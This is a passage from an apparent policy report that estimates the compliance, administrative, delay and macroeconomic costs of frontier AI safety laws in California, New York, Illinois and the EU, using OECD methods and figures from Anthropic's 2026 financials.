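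If a shortage doubled the daily rate to $5,000, the Illinois audit would cost $750,000 instead of $375,000. The developer in this example also pays for voluntary tests of four models, which take 320 days of evaluators' time a year. The higher rate would add $800,000 a year to the cost of those tests, more than the price of the audit. An official who treated the tests as business as usual would miss this increase, even though the law caused it.

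The higher rate costs the developer money, but not all of it is a cost to society. If evaluators do the same 320 days of work as before, the extra $800,000 is a transfer from the developer to them. The shortage imposes a cost on others if it prevents some tests from taking place.

Prices could also fall later. The OECD gives the example of double-glazed windows, which can become much cheaper once a rule makes them a standard product. Brundage and colleagues propose standard procedures, accreditation for auditors and automation where possible, which could make audits cheaper. If the five-person audit took 20 days instead of 30 and the daily rate fell to $2,000 per person, it would cost $200,000.

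Audit costs may not change the way window costs did, because an auditor has to learn each developer's systems. The second audit by the same firm should be quicker than the first. But an auditor that expects to be hired again every year has a reason to keep its client happy. The Illinois ban on payments that depend on the result only partly solves this problem. A rule that made developers change auditors regularly would help, but each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems, and the developer would pay for that time.

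The OECD recommends giving one estimate at current prices and another at adjusted prices. It also warns that, in an extreme case, a shortage can prevent firms from complying by the deadline. Illinois reduced this risk by allowing almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, while the White House deadline leaves much less time.

### Tests that cost the developer nothing

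Government institutes and non-profits may test models without charging the developer. The external services cost is then zero, but the testers still use staff, computers and office space that could have gone to other work.

The OECD considers a similar case, in which members of a profession help to enforce its rules for little or no pay. It lets officials value this work at the market rate or at what the members are actually paid, but asks them to say which they used and to mention the work's true value even if they can't put a figure on it.

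If a non-profit uses donations to test a model, and the work would have cost $200,000 on the market, an estimate of the developer's costs should exclude that amount. An estimate of total regulatory costs should include it only if the non-profit would not have tested the model without the law.

A free test can still create costs for the developer. The developer's engineers have to set up access and answer questions, and the developer may give the testers computing power. These costs belong under labour and computing, because the testers send no invoice to record as an external service.

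Spending on government testing should also count as a cost of a law only if the law caused it. British taxpayers pay for AISI's staff time on the Zero Energy network, and no American state law caused that spending. But if a new law led a public institute to test ten more models a year, the extra spending would be part of the government's cost of administering the law. If the institute had no money for more staff, it would have to drop other work, and the loss would be whatever that work would have achieved.

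Free testing also makes cost estimates depend on public funding. A developer that relies on a public institute pays nothing for testing this year, but could have to pay $800,000 to test four models if the institute lost its funding. Officials should therefore show what the tests would cost at market rates, even when they are free.

### What California expected to spend

Governments can often estimate their own costs more easily than those of firms. The OECD notes that most of the information they need is internal, and that an agency usually has to prepare detailed figures when it asks for a larger budget. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gave the following estimates of the state's own costs in August 2025.

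| Part of government | Expected cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year | Eight staff and outside consultants to review incidents, publish reports and enforce the law |
| Government Operations Agency | $2.5 million in total | Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster |
| Labor Commissioner | Unknown, possibly significant | Enforcing protections for whistleblowers |
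| Courts | About $1,000 per hour in a courtroom | Hearing enforcement and whistleblower cases |
| University of California | Unknown, possibly significant | Running CalCompute, if the university hosts it |

The Department of Justice said it could not do the work within its existing budget. Its $2 million comes to $250,000 for each of the eight posts, although some of it would go to consultants.

These figures are for the July version of the bill, under which developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General, who would also have received audit summaries starting in 2030. The enacted law doesn't require audits, and developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Attorney General still enforces the law and reports on whistleblowing, and the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. The state no longer has to handle audit summaries,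 but three agencies now have to learn the law and assign staff to it, so the total could be higher or lower than $2 million.

An official following the OECD's categories would also leave out the courtroom costs and any part of the $2 million that pays for lawyers to bring civil cases. The OECD counts the cost of administrative penalties under administration and enforcement, but not the cost of taking a company to court, which it regards as part of the wider justice system and too unpredictable to estimate in advance.

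The $2.5 million for CalCompute is a cost of SB 53 but not of regulating developers, because CalCompute is meant to support research and give more people access to computing power. Adding it to the cost of incident reports and safety frameworks would overstate the cost of the safety rules.

How work is divided between developers and the state affects the costs of both. The OECD warns that flexible rules can be cheaper for firms but more expensive to administer, because checking compliance takes more judgement. California lets each developer write its own framework, so an official checking whether five developers comply has to understand five different documents. Illinois gives much of this checking to auditors whom the developers pay. A small government budget may therefore mean that a law requires little checking, as in California, or that developers pay for it, as in Illinois.

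### Fees and double counting

California's legislature expected taxpayers to fund the Department of Justice's work through the state's General Fund. New York and Illinois instead charge large developers a pro rata fee. New York's fee also covers indirect costs, according to the State Senate's text. The Illinois General Assembly based the state's fee on the agency's cost estimate for the current year plus any deficit from earlier years.

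Neither law sets an amount. If New York's office cost $2 million a year and five large developers paid equal shares, each would owe $400,000, or $1 million if only two companies qualified. The clause creating the levy doesn't specify whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on something like revenue. If shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the bill.

Because these fees are transfers, the OECD recommends recording the regulator's full spending first, then showing how much of it developers repay through fees. The table applies this method to a regulator that spends $2 million a year and developers that spend $5 million on their own compliance work.

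| | No fee | Fee covers half | Fee covers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's spending | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Fees from developers | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Net cost to taxpayers | $2 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Developers' costs, including fees | $5 million | $6 million | $7 million |
| **Total cost** | **$7 million** | **$7 million** | **$7 million** |

The total cost is the net cost to taxpayers plus the developers' costs. Adding the regulator's full $2 million to the developers' $7 million would give $9 million, which counts the fee twice.

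Developers will still care about the fee because they have to pay it. The fee could also change how the regulator behaves. An agency that recovers all its spending from a few companies has less reason to economise than one that must ask the legislature for funds, and the companies have more reason to complain about its budget.

### Why fines do not count

Fines are not compliance costs, because companies pay them for failing to comply. They are also transfers, like fees. In Illinois, civil penalties under the act go into a fund run by the Attorney General.

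Counting fines as compliance costs would be misleading. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million in the July version to $1 million in the enacted law. If fines counted, that cut alone would make the law seem cheaper to obey, even for a developer that never broke it.

Fines affect how many companies comply. An Illinois audit at $375,000 costs less than the maximum penalty for missing one, even for a first violation. If a shortage of auditors raised the price to $4 million, above the $3 million maximum for repeat violations, a company that considered only the immediate cost might prefer to pay the penalty. Companies would also have to consider their reputation with customers and regulators.

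Some payments after a violation are fees or external services costs rather than fines. A developer in Illinois that fails to pay its share of the regulator's costs can owe the unpaid amount as well as a civil penalty. The unpaid amount is still a fee, so an official should treat it as a transfer from the developer to the state. If a developer misses an audit and pays for one later, the auditor's bill is still an external services cost.

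## Delay, diverted resources and the cost of capital

Compliance uses money, staff and computing power that could have earned a return elsewhere, and it can delay the sale of a new model. Developers aren't billed for these losses, but a delay of a few weeks could cost a large developer more than all its audits, filings and tests.

### Two measures of the same capital

Financial cost is the capital that compliance ties up, multiplied by the rate the firm pays for that capital. A benchmark interest rate is usually accurate enough. For officials who need a precise rate, the OECD suggests the weighted average cost of capital, which averages the returns that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much capital each supplies.

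Opportunity cost values the same capital at the return on its best alternative use, minus any return the firm gets from its compliance spending. Suppose compliance ties up $10 million for a year:

- **Financial cost:** at a 10% cost of capital, $1 million
- **Opportunity cost:** if the best alternative returns 40% and compliance returns nothing, $4 million

The cost is $1 million or $4 million, depending on the measure used, and adding the two to get $5 million would count the same cost twice. Readers of the OECD's guidance can easily miss this because each measure has its own heading.

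The better measure depends on whether the firm can raise more money. A firm that can borrow another $10 million at 10% will still invest in the project that returns 40%, so compliance costs it $1 million. If it cannot borrow, it has to give up the project and loses $4 million.

The largest developers can raise money easily. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Spending $10 million on security hardware would not force Anthropic to cancel anything, so financial cost is the better measure, and the annual-cost formula for equipment already includes that cost.

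### Diverted staff and chips

A developer may find it harder to replace a researcher's time than to raise money. Direct labour costs already include the wages for that time, so an official should add only the amount by which the lost work was worth more than the wages.

Suppose engineers who cost $233 an hour spend 5,000 hours on compliance, and their usual work is worth $400 an hour to the company:

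- Wages, under direct labour: $1,165,000
- Excess value of the lost work, under opportunity cost: $835,000
- Total: $2 million

Adding the full $2 million to the wages would count the wages twice and give $3,165,000. If the developer hires new people for the compliance work, existing staff don't have to leave their other work, and the excess is close to zero.

Similar reasoning applies to chips. A developer that takes chips away from training can often rent replacements, and then it loses only the rent, which may be high. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that this short-term computing cost $5 billion in the quarter. An official should therefore value diverted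 chips at the short-term price, unless no replacements are available to rent.

### A formula for the cost of delay

A simple formula gives the profit a developer loses when a law postpones a release:

**Cost of delay = days of delay × extra daily profit from the new model × share never recovered**

The extra daily profit is what the company would earn with the new model on sale, minus what it earns with the old one. Using the company's whole profit would overstate the loss, because customers keep paying for the old model during the delay.

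Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale make it possible to try the formula on a leading developer. The table uses figures from Nolan and Sacra.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin, before share awards and some charitable charges | 19% | 15% |
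| Revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the third-quarter revenue more exactly as $16.95 billion, or about $184 million a day. A new model that raised this by 10% would add $18.4 million a day. The profit on those extra sales depends on which costs rise with them.

The adjusted operating margin of 15% is probably too low to use here, because it is calculated after subtracting research and office costs, which are the same whether or not the new model is on sale. Without the adjustments the margin was negative, and using it in the formula would give the absurd result that delay saves money.

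At the other extreme, the developer may already have paid for the computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 70% of Anthropic's infrastructure deals by value are "non-cancellable", so the company pays even for capacity it does not use. If that capacity stood idle during a delay, nearly every dollar of lost revenue would be lost profit. But a company paying extra for short-term chips probably has other uses for spare capacity.

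A gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of serving customers, is a better guide. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter, before Anthropic had published its accounts. The third-quarter ratio in the table implies that 42% of revenue was left after computing and infrastructure costs. Sacra warns that this is not a gross margin, because those costs cover more than serving customers. The 44% is therefore only an assumption, and the true figure could be higher.

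The next table applies all three margins to a delay of 28 calendar days, or the twenty business days that the EU Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators. It assumes that the developer eventually recovers only half of the lost profit.

| Share of extra revenue kept as profit | Extra daily profit | Cost of a 28-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2.8 million | $39 million |
| 44% | $8.1 million | $113 million |
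| 100% | $18.4 million | $258 million |

At the middle margin, each day of delay costs about $4 million, more than ten times the $375,000 assumed earlier for an Illinois audit. A one-day error in the release date therefore affects the cost estimate more than a 50% error in the audit fee.

### How uncertain the inputs are

The 10% increase in revenue is a guess. Anthropic's average daily revenue rose by about $57 million between the second and third quarters. If a single new model had caused all of that growth, the 28-day delay would have cost about $350 million at the 44% margin. But some of the growth probably came from new customers and wider use of existing models. New models can also reduce revenue per task. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

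Estimates of the cost of delay also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) puts Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.7 billion, or about $52 million a day. By the third quarter, daily revenue was 3.5 times as high, so a delay of the same length would have cost about 3.5 times as much.

The share of delayed earnings that a developer never recovers depends on what happens at the end of the model's life. Suppose the new model would earn an extra $8.1 million a day for 180 days before a better one replaced it.

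- **The replacement arrives on the original date.** The developer loses 28 days of extra profit for good, or $227 million.
- **The replacement is also 28 days late.** The developer still gets its 180 days, but four weeks later. At a 10% cost of capital, waiting for about $1.46 billion costs $11 million, or 5% of the first figure.

The table's 50% lies between these cases. MarketWatch reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. This suggests a higher share, because a company that used the old model for a month's work will not pay to do the work again. The share can exceed 100% if customers switch to a rival and stay there.

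### Testing alongside other launch work

A 28-day test by outside evaluators delays a release by 28 days only if the developer has nothing else left to do. The developer may still be running its own tests, improving safeguards and preparing servers during that time. The delay is then only the number of days the outside tests continue after the other work is finished. The table uses the 44% margin.

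| Other launch work remaining when outside tests start | Delay from a 28-day test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | $113 million |
| 14 days | 14 days | $57 million |
| 21 days | 7 days | $28 million |
| 28 days or more | None | Zero |

A developer can therefore save a lot by giving evaluators a nearly finished version early, though later training may change the model and force them to repeat some tests. If the evaluators find a serious problem, fixing it could take longer than the tests. That extra time is a cost of the law unless the developer would have found the problem and delayed the release anyway.

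### Which laws make developers wait

Many of the duties in frontier AI laws cannot delay a release because they aren't tied to one. For example, the Illinois audit is annual, and developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong.

California requires a transparency report with each new model but sets no waiting period before release. A developer that drafts the report during testing should lose little or no time, and AI tools may shorten the drafting. The EU Code's outside evaluations are more likely to delay a release, although a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" does not need them.

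**Approval by a regulator.** No law in force in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires a frontier developer to get permission before each release, though the proposed MONITOR Act would. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Developers do not have to apply to the Commission first, but an intervention could still delay a launch.

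*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a possible full approval system, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and on experiments to test whether the model meets them. The developer would run the experiments after training and could release the model only once the regulator was satisfied.

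Agreeing on the experiments during training would save time at the end. But the developer could face two waits, one before training and one before release, and neither would have a predictable length unless the law set a deadline. Such deadlines can also grow. *Certified Safe* notes that a 1938 US act gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days. With the 44% margin and the other assumptions above, a 60-day wait would cost an AI developer $243 million and a 180-day wait $730 million. *Certified Safe* lists keeping regulatory overhead low as one of five major challenges for its proposal.

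Automation cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of a required six-month wait before releasing a model's weights. That wait would cost nothing to a company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model, but it could be very expensive for one whose business depends on releasing them.

The EU Code recommends giving evaluators twenty business days, which is partly like a fixed waiting period. Some tests now run quickly, such as AISI's hardest cyber test, where GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run. Automation could make more tests this fast, but a developer following the recommendation would still allow the full twenty days. As testing becomes cheaper, this wait could become a larger part of the Code's total cost.

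### Late releases in Europe

The best evidence on actual delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

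GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause in each of 68 cases. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release.

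The long delays that critics of European regulation cite are weak evidence about frontier safety laws. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States and Google's AI Overviews (AI-written answers to searches) nine months after, and that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Article 55's duties on testing and security did not apply until August 2025, so they cannot have directly caused these delays. Companies may have been preparing for those duties, but data protection law is a more likely explanation.

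The companies' explanations for delays are also open to dispute. According to the think tank CEPA, Google, Apple and Meta say they are holding products back out of prudence, citing data protection law, competition rules for large platforms and the AI Act. Many European policymakers suspect they are doing so to make a political point. A company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame the rules for a delay, just as it has a reason to overstate its compliance costs in a survey.

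GovAI's results are reassuring about the AI Act, but the data include only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. The study also measures only how much later a model reached Europe than the United States. If a developer finished the EU Code's tests before launching anywhere, the law would have delayed the release worldwide, and the study would not capture that delay.

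The cost of a delay also depends on the size of the affected market. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, when it was the highest-ranked model on an index of capabilities. Software developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. An estimate of the delay's cost should therefore count only the extra profit the model would have earned from EU users of the app. If those users accounted for 5% of the model's extra profit worldwide, the 71-day delay would cost about as much as a worldwide delay of three and a half days.

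### Delays without a safety law

Some of the clearest delays in 2026 had causes other than safety laws. On 30 November, Johnson reported that Anthropic had delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

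At the 44% margin, a six-week delay would cost about $170 million. Anthropic appears to have chosen the delay itself, so the cost belongs in the base case. If outside evaluators can do their 28 days of testing during those six weeks, the EU Code adds no delay to this release.

The US government has also interrupted sales. In June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Montti (2026) reported the suspension on 13 June in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*, and Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin to return on 1 July. The interruption therefore lasted about 18 days and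 came from export controls, so its cost should not count towards the frontier AI laws either.

Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI first gave the model only to a small group of partners and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". An official can estimate the daily cost of a staggered release by multiplying the daily loss from a full delay by the share of extra profit that would have come from customers still waiting. If the first partners accounted for 30% of that profit, each day would cost 70% as much as a day of full delay.

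The administration's request, which followed the executive order on voluntary review, shows that a developer can face something close to an approval requirement without any law imposing one. Outsiders cannot yet estimate how much delay these reviews will cause, because the White House has not published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

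### Whether a race makes delay the largest cost

Those who see delay as the largest cost of regulation point out that AI companies grow quickly and build on their own earlier work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that opportunity costs may become much larger than compliance costs over time because growth compounds. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, a law that set the whole company back by 28 days would reduce its revenue on any later date by about 11%, or about $1.9 billion in a quarter the size of the last one.

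This calculation assumes that all the company's work stops for four weeks. During a release delay, the company can still sign up customers, build data centres and train the next model. Its researchers can often use the finished model, since the EU Code's testing period and California's transparency report apply to release. This internal use matters because, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A rule requiring permission before training would threaten the plan much more than a delay before release would.

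A delay can cost each developer less if its rivals must wait as well. Suppose that $5 million of the $8.1 million in extra daily profit would come from customers who leave other developers, and $3.1 million from new uses of AI. A developer that waits alone loses both. If all developers wait equally long at the same stage, none can take the others' customers, so each loses only the profit from new uses. If half of the lost profit is never recovered, the 28-day delay costs each developer $43 million, compared with $113 million for a developer that waits alone.

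Anthropic's public position fits this reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Yet a month after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. The company evidently thought it could survive a delay that long, even if a longer one would be too great a commercial risk.

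A common rule still affects some developers more than others. A company about to release a model loses more from a 28-day wait than one that released its model last month. The rule may also not apply to foreign rivals. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes the worry that strict American rules could help Chinese developers catch up, but adds that China also regulates its own AI industry.

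Another reply is that part of the loss is a transfer between firms. If one developer waits alone and rivals keep the customers it would have won, they gain the $5 million a day in profit that it loses. Over 28 days, with half never recovered, $70 million of the $113 million would go to rivals and $43 million would be a loss to developers as a group. An estimate of one developer's costs should include the full $113 million, but an estimate of total regulatory costs should leave out the $70 million and add the losses of users who wait for a better model.

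## Effects on prices, competition and the wider economy

When a law delays a model, the people who would have used it also lose something. This is an indirect cost, the OECD's term for the second-round effects of changes in behaviour that a rule causes.

In the OECD's example, a tax on factory emissions makes some products more expensive, so some consumers switch to alternatives they like less. They lose consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay for it. Suppose a new AI model is worth $100 a month to a designer in Europe, an older one is worth $70, and both cost $20. If a law leads the developer to withhold the new model from Europe, her surplus falls from $80 to $50. She bears an indirect cost of $30 a month, even though the law places no duties on her.

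A single regulation rarely causes macroeconomic costs, such as lower GDP or employment, but the OECD notes that these costs can be highly significant when they occur. Frontier AI laws regulate only a handful of companies, but many other businesses use those companies' models, so the effects could spread.

### From a developer's costs to GDP

A duty on a few developers could reach the wider economy in five steps:

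1. The law raises developers' costs.
2. Developers raise prices, withhold products or decide not to enter the market.
3. Other businesses adopt AI more slowly.
4. Developers and their customers invest less.
5. Productivity and GDP grow more slowly.

Direct evidence about the effects of frontier AI laws is mostly limited to signs that developers have spent something on compliance, such as new frameworks and filings. No study appears to measure how these laws affect AI prices, the number of developers, adoption or investment.

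Any effect on the largest developers' prices is probably tiny. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If the laws cost it $50 million a year, a deliberately high figure, and it passed all of this on to customers, a $100 bill would rise by 7 cents. The bill might not rise at all, because an audit costs the same however many customers a developer has. Prices could still rise later if the laws kept competitors out.

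Safety rules can raise prices much more when they affect every unit a firm produces. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. Most duties in frontier AI laws arise once a year or once per model. The EU's duty to mitigate risks is a partial exception, since a developer might meet it with software that screens every request. If a developer spent 58% of its revenue on computing and screening raised that spending by 2%, prices would have to rise by about 1.2% to cover it. That would be a cost of the law only if the developer would not otherwise have screened requests.

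The evidence on withheld products is better, but it points mainly to other laws as the cause. GovAI's study of late releases in Europe attributed them mainly to data protection law, not the AI Act. Meyers (2025) writes in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that technology companies appear to have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe partly because of the Act. Both could be right, because a company can release a model to software developers while holding back a feature built on it. But Meyers does not say how many features were affected or by how much.

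Companies may have more reason to withhold products now that the European Commission can enforce the Act. Stan reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $68 billion in revenue, 3% is about $2 billion. However, Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly, so withholding a model may not remove this risk.

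In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model. OpenAI limited the release to the United States, which also left out customers abroad (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). Their loss of access was not an indirect cost of the EU or state laws.

Europe's slow adoption of AI is also weak evidence against these laws. Meyers cites a survey in which only about 13% of European firms said they used AI, but the survey predates the Act's duties on frontier developers. He also notes that most uses of AI face few duties under the Act, and that other factors seem to contribute much more to Europe's weak growth.

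Investment depends partly on what investors expect the rules to become. Meyers points out that the Commission can change which models count as posing systemic risk, and that unexpected duties could destroy the business case for a product. The OECD's *Smart Regulations, Strong Business* found that business organisations in 80% of the countries surveyed reported that regulation had a negative effect on investment, and in 73% that it had a negative effect on innovation. These are opinions about regulation in general, from groups that represent business, so they are weak evidence of how much investment frontier AI laws might deter.

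### Compliance costs and productivity in American states

*Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper by Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026), offers some evidence on the last step, from regulation to productivity. It estimates the share of American wages that pays for regulatory tasks, using a method similar to Trebbi and Zhang's. The share rose from 4.0% in 2012 to 4.2% in 2024. The paper links this rise to a 0.5% fall in labour productivity and a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of workers employed by young firms.

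*Time for a regulatory reset?* (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, 2025) compares changes within states between 2012 and 2023 to see whether productivity grew more slowly where compliance costs rose most. This removes the effect of permanent differences between states, but other changes over the same period could still produce an association. For example, hospitals in a state with an ageing population might hire more staff. If hospital jobs involve many regulatory tasks and have low measured productivity, compliance costs would rise and average productivity would fall, even if no rule had changed.

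The size of the association is also a reason for some caution. Wages for regulatory tasks came to about $521 billion in 2024, or 1.8% of GDP. A rise of 0.2 percentage points in their share of wages is about $25 billion a year, while a 0.5% fall in productivity would reduce output by about $145 billion a year. Either each extra dollar of compliance work reduces output by almost six dollars, perhaps because regulation also discourages new firms, or part of the fall has other causes.

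The paper covers rules on all firms, so its result can't simply be applied to laws that regulate a few. If five frontier developers each spent $50 million a year on compliance staff, their total of $250 million would be 1% of the $25 billion increase. Scaling down the result in proportion gives a productivity loss of 0.005%, which would be too small to detect in national statistics.

Even much higher compliance costs for a few companies would be very small relative to the wider economy. CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025) estimates that complying with EU digital rules costs the five largest American technology companies $2.2 billion a year. Although this figure comes from an industry group and covers much more than AI safety, it equals only about 0.008% of American GDP. If frontier AI laws have a noticeable macroeconomic cost, it will probably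 come from businesses having worse or fewer models to use, rather than from compliance spending.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a common example of how regulation can reduce consumer choice. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third in 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million. The rate of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

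The apps that left had few users, so consumers probably lost little. The fall in new apps mattered more because developers could not predict which ones would succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that some of the apps that were never released would have succeeded. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how developers enter the market and how consumers choose apps to estimate that consumer surplus would eventually fall by 32%.

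Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced a new technical standard, and later removed apps that did not meet it. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar fall.

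This objection is strong against the claim that apps left, but weaker against the claim that fewer new apps were launched. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot easily explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The 32% figure is still uncertain because the GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever it is based, so it is hard to find unaffected apps for comparison.

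The GDPR applies to firms of all sizes, and compliance can be a large part of the cost of a small app. For an app that costs $20,000 to build, $5,000 of legal work would raise the cost of entering the market by 25%, whereas $2 million of compliance work would raise it by less than 1% for a frontier model that costs $300 million to develop. The GDPR also reduced some developers' income by restricting targeted advertising, which frontier AI laws do not restrict.

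The point about unpredictability does apply to AI, because nobody knows which new developer will succeed. If a law deterred even one, the loss to consumers could be larger than an estimate based on that company's expected revenue.

### The €31 billion estimate for the AI Act

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost to the European economy is €31 billion over five years. It comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release on the draft Act from the Center for Data Innovation. The centre is part of ITIF, an American think tank that generally supports industry. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. ITIF (2021) said the estimate left out costs it could not quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

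The figures came from a study that the think tank CEPS and its partners carried out for the Commission. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused them. The study estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses students. Mueller appeared to have applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems were high-risk. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

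According to Tech Monitor, Mueller answered that the sectors with high-risk uses make up up to 35% of the European economy. The Commission replied that not every use of AI in those sectors is high-risk. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions. The last row covers the case where companies already do half of the required work.

| Share of AI investment that bears the 17% cost | Five-year cost |
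|---|---|
| All of it | €31 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 10%, with half the work already done | €1.6 billion |

CEPS has the better argument on coverage, because the main duties apply to particular uses of AI rather than whole sectors. But its 10% figure was also an assumption, and it acknowledged that one could reasonably argue for a higher or lower total. Another reply, Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, looked at costs to individual organisations and left the macroeconomic question for later.

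Mueller also objected to subtracting work that companies already do from the law's estimated cost. He said there would be less need for the law if companies already met its requirements. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. A law that costs most companies little can still be useful if it changes what the others do.

None of these totals includes the cost of the duties on frontier developers, including those in Article 55. Meyers explains that legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the final negotiations, influenced by the release of ChatGPT. The €31 billion is therefore an estimate for thousands of firms that build or use high-risk systems.

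The same is probably true of most of a newer estimate from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also cites a high estimate of €600,000 per company. At €600,000 each, 5,500 companies would have to comply to reach €3.3 billion, far more than the number of frontier developers.

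### Whether the laws protect large developers from competition

Compliance often has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. The OECD reports that such costs are widely seen as penalising new and small firms disproportionately. Mueller similarly argued that, under the AI Act, the cost of setting up a quality management system falls mainly on newcomers if established companies already have one.

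The American state laws avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. The table uses assumed costs of $2 million a year for the full set of duties and $50,000 for the basic duties.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Duties | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains below 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | None | 0% |
| Trains above 10^26 FLOP | $400 million | Basic | 0.01% |
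| Trains above 10^26 FLOP | $600 million | Full | 0.33% |
| Trains above 10^26 FLOP | $68 billion | Full | 0.003% |

As a share of revenue, costs are highest for a company that has just become "large", at 0.33%. That is more than 100 times the share for the biggest developer. The difference gives the biggest developer an advantage, but a cost of 0.33% of revenue is unlikely to decide which companies survive.

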